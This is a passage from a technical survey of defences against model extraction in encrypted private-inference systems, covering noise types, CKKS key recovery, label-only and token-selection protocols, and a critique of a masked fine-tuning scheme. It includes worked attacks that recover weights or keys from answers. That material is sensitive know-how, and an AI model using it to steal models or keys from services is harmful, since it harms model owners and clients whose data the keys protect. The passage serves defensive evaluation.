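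Targeted distortion has to be compared with random noise that degrades the service equally for users, and it doesn't always do better. Mazeika and colleagues tested a simple baseline that shifts each answer towards a randomly chosen wrong label. When the service gave up one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, this baseline raised the surrogate's error by only 0.8 points, compared with 7.4 for gradient redirection. On CUB200, with bird photographs as queries, the increases were 8.2 and 13.8 points. Calculating the distortion gave the owner almost no extra protection when the copier used unrelated photographs and the service gave up five points. The surrogate's error was then 65.1% with random distortion, 65.2% with gradient redirection and 62.1% with prediction poisoning.

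## Putting noise or restricted outputs inside a private inference protocol

On an ordinary server, the model's owner can round each answer or add noise to it before the client receives it. In private inference the server never has the unencrypted answer, so the owner has to build any such change into the encrypted computation. When a vendor mentions "noise", the owner needs to know which kind, because the random errors that encryption schemes rely on do not stop a client from learning the model through its answers.

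### Three kinds of noise

A small change to the toy encryption described earlier shows the difference. The client's secret number is now 10,007. To encrypt an input, the client multiplies it by 100, then adds a small error and a random multiple of the secret. An input of 3 with an error of 1 becomes 301, and an input of 5 with an error of 10 becomes 510, each plus some multiple of 10,007. The server applies its model, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 4, writing the 4 as 400. The client divides the result by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, 1,512. The nearest hundred is 1,500, so the score is 15.

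Output noise changes the score itself. If the server adds 200 before returning the ciphertext, the client gets 17 instead of 15, and rounding can't correct the error.

The leftover 12 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 10, the sum of the server's weights multiplied by the client's own errors. A client who chose those errors on purpose can work out both weights from it in a single query. To prevent this, the server adds flooding noise, a random error large enough to hide the 12 but too small to change the rounded score. Cryptographers call the goal circuit privacy, meaning that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the server's computation except the answer.

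Decryption noise protects the secret key in approximate schemes such as CKKS, which many private inference systems use for real numbers. The key holder adds this noise to the decrypted result before sharing it with anyone else.

| Noise | Who adds it | What it protects | Effect on extraction from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output noise | The server, to the encrypted answer | The model, against a client who studies the answers | More queries or a less exact copy |
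| Flooding noise | The server, to the error in the ciphertext | The model, against a client who studies the error | None |
| Decryption noise | The key holder, to the decrypted result | The key, against anyone who sees both the ciphertext and the result | None if the client holds the key |

### What flooding costs and when it works

The leftover error can reveal more than weights. According to *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018), a client might work out how many layers a network has from the error in the result, because every multiplication makes the error grow. Unused positions in a ciphertext can also leak information. One CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, and according to *Data-driven control on encrypted data* (2020), the positions outside the answer can still hold partial results. The server can set them to zero, which takes one more multiplication, or mask them with large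 random numbers.

Flooding noise has to be far larger than the error it hides. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, state the usual bound for Gaussian noise. If a ciphertext has *n* coefficients with errors of at most *B*, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

statistical distance ≤ *nB* / σ

The statistical distance is the largest change the error could make to the probability of anything the client might observe. With 8,192 coefficients and errors of up to 1,000, keeping this distance below one in a million requires noise of about 8 × 10¹², eight billion times the largest error. The scheme needs room for this noise below the message, which makes the ciphertexts larger and the arithmetic slower. *XONN* (2019) estimates that flooding would make the encrypted part of Gazelle, an early hybrid protocol, 3 to 3.6 times slower. That part took 22% of the total time on one small digit-recognition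 network, so the whole computation would take roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as long.

A vendor may have left flooding out for this reason. The Gazelle paper describes ways to provide circuit privacy, but its implementation leaves them out. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) reports that two popular encryption libraries, Lattigo and Microsoft SEAL, did not provide circuit privacy at the time. It also says that the proof for flooding holds only if the client follows the protocol, generates its keys honestly and starts from fresh ciphertexts. The client in the toy example violated these conditions by choosing its errors. The same paper also leaves the defence out, and it considers practical attacks that use the error to be limited, at least for its own deep and complex computations.

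Flooding works only against this side channel. The client in the toy example still receives the score, 15, and can solve for the two weights and the constant from three such scores.

### Why CKKS needs noise at decryption

CKKS doesn't separate the message from the error. In the toy version, the client would decrypt 15.12 and accept the last digits as a small inaccuracy. If the client publishes 15.12, anyone who also has the ciphertext, say 31,533, can subtract 1,512 from it and get 30,021, which is a multiple of the secret. If another ciphertext and result give 50,035, the largest number that divides both is the secret, 10,007. If the client had published only the rounded score of 15, the subtraction would have given 30,033, which is not a multiple of the secret.

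Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that a similar calculation recovers real CKKS keys. In private inference, this mostly endangers the client. If a hospital sends its decrypted risk scores back to the laboratory, which already has the ciphertexts, the laboratory could recover the key and read every patient's data. Li and Micciancio proposed adding Gaussian noise to the result before releasing it. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) contains a machine-readable definition of this defence. In that definition, only decryption changes, and the width of the noise grows with the bound on the error.

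The noise has to match the computation. Narasimhan reports that attacks published in 2024 got around the defence when the owner had set the parameters for one computation and then ran another. A proposal from the same year adds a check that the parameters match the computation, but version 1.5.1 of OpenFHE, the library Narasimhan uses, does not include this check.

None of this hinders a client who extracts the model, since that client holds the key and sees the result before adding any noise. This changes when the model itself is encrypted. In HE-OFT, several organisations jointly train the last layer of a classifier and keep it encrypted under a key they share. Anyone who recovered that key could decrypt the layer, so protecting the key also protects the weights from being stolen that way. The labels the system returns still reveal as much as before.

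### Encryption errors can't replace output noise

SAFHIRE is one of the private inference systems that let the client decrypt each linear layer's output in shuffled order. Its designers argued that the shuffling and the encryption's random errors together gave a form of differential privacy that limited what the client could learn about the model. Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Shuffling is Not Enough* that the errors gave no such protection.

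The layer's outputs lie on a grid, and decryption is correct only if the error is less than half a grid step, so the client can remove the error by rounding. If the step is 1, a true value of 6 always comes back between 5.5 and 6.5, and a true value of 7 between 6.5 and 7.5. These ranges don't overlap, so one answer is enough to tell the values apart, whatever privacy parameter the designers attach to the noise. Kim and Lee add that the claimed guarantee compared different inputs to one model, whereas protecting the model would require comparing different models on the same input.

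For a layer with *d* inputs, *d* + 1 queries gave the client the exact set of values produced by each input, but not their order. Kim and Lee recovered these sets for all 21 linear layers of a small image network with 5,712 queries. The sets contain less information than the full weights, but they were enough to recognise which of 20 similar networks the server was running and to trace 15 fine-tuned networks to their originals. They also made surrogates up to 3.1 percentage points more accurate.

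They then increased the noise beyond the limit for exact decryption, so that it became noise in every layer's output. At 100 times the limit, the network kept its accuracy of 82.2% and the client still identified the right network every time. At 1,000 times, the client could do no better than guess, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. This is a harder test of the defence than weight recovery would be, because recognising a network takes less precision than copying it. At 100 times the limit, the largest error in a typical set of recovered values was about 0.11, which could spoil an exact copy made from single queries. The client could reduce this error by repeating queries, as long as the shuffling stayed fixed.

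### Adding output noise before the client decrypts

Narasimhan lists adding noise to the decrypted score among the possible defences against extraction. In the example of the hospital and the laboratory, however, the hospital decrypts the score, so it could read the true value and skip the noise. The laboratory therefore has to draw the noise and add it while the score is still encrypted, which takes one addition. In a hybrid protocol, the server can add the noise to its final share of the answer before sending it. If the score is 6, the client's share is −4, the server's share is 10 and the noise is 0.07, the server sends 10.07 and the client computes 6.07.

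The client can't subtract noise it doesn't know, so the noise is safe as long as the server draws it from a good random source and keeps it secret. But an implementation can get the details wrong in several ways.

One ciphertext can carry thousands of inputs, and the server needs to draw noise separately for each answer. If it adds the same 0.07 to all of them, a client can send the zero input and the four unit inputs of the five-query attack in one message, then cancel the noise by subtracting the zero input's answer from the others. Separate noise prevents this, but the client can still send 4,096 copies of one input and average the answers, which cuts noise of 0.1 to about 0.0016. The owner therefore has to count inputs rather than messages, as with query limits.

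The server also has to scale the noise before converting it to the whole numbers that encryption requires. *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains that encrypting standard Gaussian noise and then multiplying it does not give properly scaled Gaussian noise. For example, if the encoded noise can only be −1, 0, 1 or 2 and the server multiplies it by 10, a returned score of 67 reveals that the true score ends in 7.

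If the client receives only a label, the protocol must add noise to the scores before picking the largest. Adding 0.1 to label 3 would give 3.1, which the client would round back to 3.

When several organisations own a model, they may not want one another to know the noise. In one of Narasimhan's experiments, each site adds its own Gaussian draw to its contribution before encrypting it. The parties decrypt only the sum, so a site that knows its own draw can't remove the others'.

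### PRICURE's noise has a different target

*PRICURE* (Jarin, 2021) combines encrypted computation with output noise but does not test extraction. Two servers compute on secret shares of many owners' models. A trusted aggregator then combines the answers, adds random noise, picks a label and encrypts it for the client. The aggregator sees the true answers, so the owners have to trust it more than they trust the servers.

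The noise is meant to stop membership inference, in which a client tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It lowered the attack's accuracy from 57.1% to 51.2% for models trained on clothing images, and from 61.2% to 52.1% for models trained on hospital stays. Guessing gives 50%. Jarin lists model extraction among the attacks a client might try but tests only membership inference.

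The accuracy figures suggest that the noise would hardly hinder someone copying the model. With 40 owners, the service classified 82.8% of the clothing images correctly at that noise setting, the same as without noise, so a copier would be training on labels that were just as accurate. An owner should therefore ask which attack a vendor used to set the noise.

### When the server can't read the query

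Many of the defences in the preceding sections, such as adding noise fixed by the input or giving false answers when the model is unsure, depend on the input or the answer. Kanpak and colleagues note that a server computing on ciphertexts "cannot inspect, compare, or branch on a value". Such a server can't recognise a repeated input, because encrypting the same number twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts.

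The owner could make the protocol compute these defences under encryption. Nobody seems to have tested this for noise fixed by the input, so the difficulties below are inferences from how the schemes work. The simplest noise, a secret linear function of the input such as 0.03*x*₁, does not prevent copying. It makes a true weight of 2 behave exactly like a weight of 2.03, so the client recovers 2.03 from the usual queries and has a perfect copy of the service. The noise has to change unpredictably from one input to the next, which requires a scrambling function with many non-linear steps, the kind homomorphic encryption handles worst.

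CKKS causes a further problem because each encryption of an input carries a slightly different error. If the scrambling function is sensitive to the last digit, it would return new noise each time the client repeated a query, and the client could average the noise away. To prevent this, the protocol would have to round the encrypted input before scrambling it. A garbled circuit could round and scramble the input more easily because it works on exact bits, but it would add work to every query. Even with rounding, the client could get new noise by changing the input just enough that it rounds to the next value.

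Giving false answers to unusual inputs would be easier in principle, since the protocol could compare the top score with a threshold and mix in the second model's answer. But it would have to run both models on every query, because the server can't know which one to use.

A system can limit queries without adding noise or restricting outputs inside the protocol. HE-OFT gives each client a fixed number of queries and returns nothing once the client has used them up.

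### Selecting a label under encryption

Like other designers of private inference, Joye and Petitcolas (*PINFER*, 2019) leave extracting the model from its answers outside their security definition. They still criticize an earlier protocol that sends the client the raw score to work out the class from, because the score reveals more than the task requires. Their protocol for two-class models compares the score with the threshold in a single exchange of messages, using encryption that supports only addition.

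With more classes, the protocol has to find the largest of several encrypted scores. As with a ReLU, the server has to approximate each comparison with many additions and multiplications. HE-OFT arranges the comparisons as a knockout tournament. If classes A, B, C and D have logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2, it compares A with B and C with D at the same time, then compares the winners. For 100 classes this takes seven rounds, whereas going through the list one by one would take 99 comparisons in a row. The server then sets every position except the label to zero, and enough of the participating organisations together re-encrypt the label so that only the client who asked can read it.

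A query took between 443 and 1,713 seconds on one processor core, and between 56 and 255 seconds with a graphics processor. This is slow, but the protocol has to hide the scores because a client that saw them could solve for the entire secret part of the model. That part is a linear layer on features the client computes itself, as in the earlier example of a private predictor on a public encoder.

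If the protocol returns only labels, a client has to search for the boundaries between classes instead of doing that calculation. Kanpak and colleagues say that extraction remains possible and that withholding scores helps less here than it would for a network with hidden layers. As a rough estimate, four classes and 768 features give 3 × 768 unknown weights, since only the differences between classes matter. Finding each weight to about a millionth takes about 20 queries, each halving the remaining range, or about 46,000 queries in all. At 56 seconds per query, one client would need a month, compared with 12 hours for the 769 queries needed with scores. The protocol's slowness therefore adds protection, but that protection will shrink as the encryption gets faster, so the owner still needs the allowance.

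### Selecting a token under encryption

A language model chooses among far more options. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) introduces CutMax, which finds the largest of about 150,000 encrypted scores in a few seconds by replacing the comparisons with a repeated polynomial calculation. The paper also gives a method for sampling at random from the most probable tokens. With these methods, a private service could return only text, as most commercial services do.

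When the protocol samples an answer, the server should supply the random number, or the two parties should generate it jointly so that neither controls it. In the four-answer example, a number below 0.70 selects A. If the client chose the number, it could try 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on to find the point where the answer changes. Twenty such queries would give A's probability to within about a millionth, far more precisely than thousands of ordinary repeats would.

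*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) made secure text generation 2.1 to 6.0 times faster. The client drafts several tokens with a small public model, and the private model checks them all in one encrypted step. The client learns which drafted tokens the private model accepted. It also receives the private model's full probabilities for one position, either that of the first rejected token or, if the model accepted every token, the position after the last draft.

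As a side effect, the client sees fewer lists of probabilities than in standard private generation, where it gets one for every token. If the private model accepts three quarters of the drafts, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 250 steps and reveals about 250 lists. Recovering the last layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, up to a linear transformation, takes slightly more than 4,096 lists. If the protocol's numbers are precise enough, a client could still do this after 17 answers, instead of five. The revealed lists also tend to come from the places where the private model disagrees with the public one, which is where a copier has the most to learn.

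Li and colleagues accept this, since their security definition allows the client to see the output probabilities. They also train the public model on the private model's answers so that it drafts better. In one test, this raised the share of accepted drafts from 24% to 61%. About a million tokens were enough for a good result, and would cost around $10 at commercial prices. For an owner worried about surrogates, this training is a small-scale distillation attack built into the protocol, although Li and colleagues describe it as harmless to the server because it uses only permitted outputs.

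An owner could change the scheme to return only the chosen token. But the client also draws the random numbers that decide whether to accept each draft. A dishonest client could choose these numbers to test whether a token's probability exceeds any given threshold, so the owner would have to change that step too.

### A mask for fine-tuned language models

Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, claim that their scheme resists extraction itself. It applies to a public language model with a small set of private weights added by fine-tuning. The client runs the public part and sends encrypted vectors to the server, which applies the private weights. Without further protection, the client could recover those weights with the method used on the linear score. The scheme therefore masks each private layer:

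*y* = *xA* + *sA* + *E* mod *q*

Here *x* is the client's vector and *A* is the private weights. The secret vector *s* stays fixed, *E* is a small random error that the server draws separately for each query, and "mod *q*" means the client learns the result only up to multiples of *q*. The owner retrains the model to work with these masked outputs. In a test on classifying sensitive messages, the retrained model was about 97% accurate.

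Zhang and colleagues support the claim with a proof that recovering *A* would solve a version of learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof requires *s* to be at least 2√*m* times as long as *q*, where *m* is the number of inputs to the layer (128 times as long for 4,096 inputs), and they acknowledge that a model may not train successfully with such values. They don't report which values they used, and they say that the hardness of the problem under a weaker condition needs further study.

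A larger gap is that the proof assumes random inputs, but a client chooses its own. The masking term *sA* is the same for every query, so it cancels when the client subtracts one answer from another. Suppose a single weight is 3, with *q* = 10 and *sA* = 8. An input of 0 might return 8.1. An input of 1 gives 11, which becomes 1 after removing a multiple of 10, and might return 0.9 with error. The difference is −7.2, or 2.8 after adding 10, which is within the error of the true weight. The client can reduce the error by repeating both queries and averaging the results. If the weight were larger than half of *q*, the client could use an input of 0.1 and multiply the difference by ten. Extracting a layer with *m* inputs takes *m* + 1 different queries, plus repeats, the same as without the mask.

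This attack follows from the published formula. Zhang and colleagues' experiments measure accuracy and speed and don't test any attacks. The proof doesn't rule this one out, because learning with errors is hard only when the solver can't choose the coefficients. The proof is also flawed because it gives the attacker many samples built from the same *A* and *s*. These differ from one another only by small errors, while random samples would be scattered. Anyone can tell the two apart by subtracting one sample from another, so the problem that the proof relies on is not hard in this form.

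The client runs the rest of the model itself, so even a mask that hid *A* perfectly would leave it with outputs that the rest of the model can use. The client could train a replacement for the private layer on its recorded vectors and the masked answers, or it could collect the final classifications. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 5,360 examples. At their reported speed of 1.61 seconds per token, a client could have the service label that many 50-token messages in about five days.
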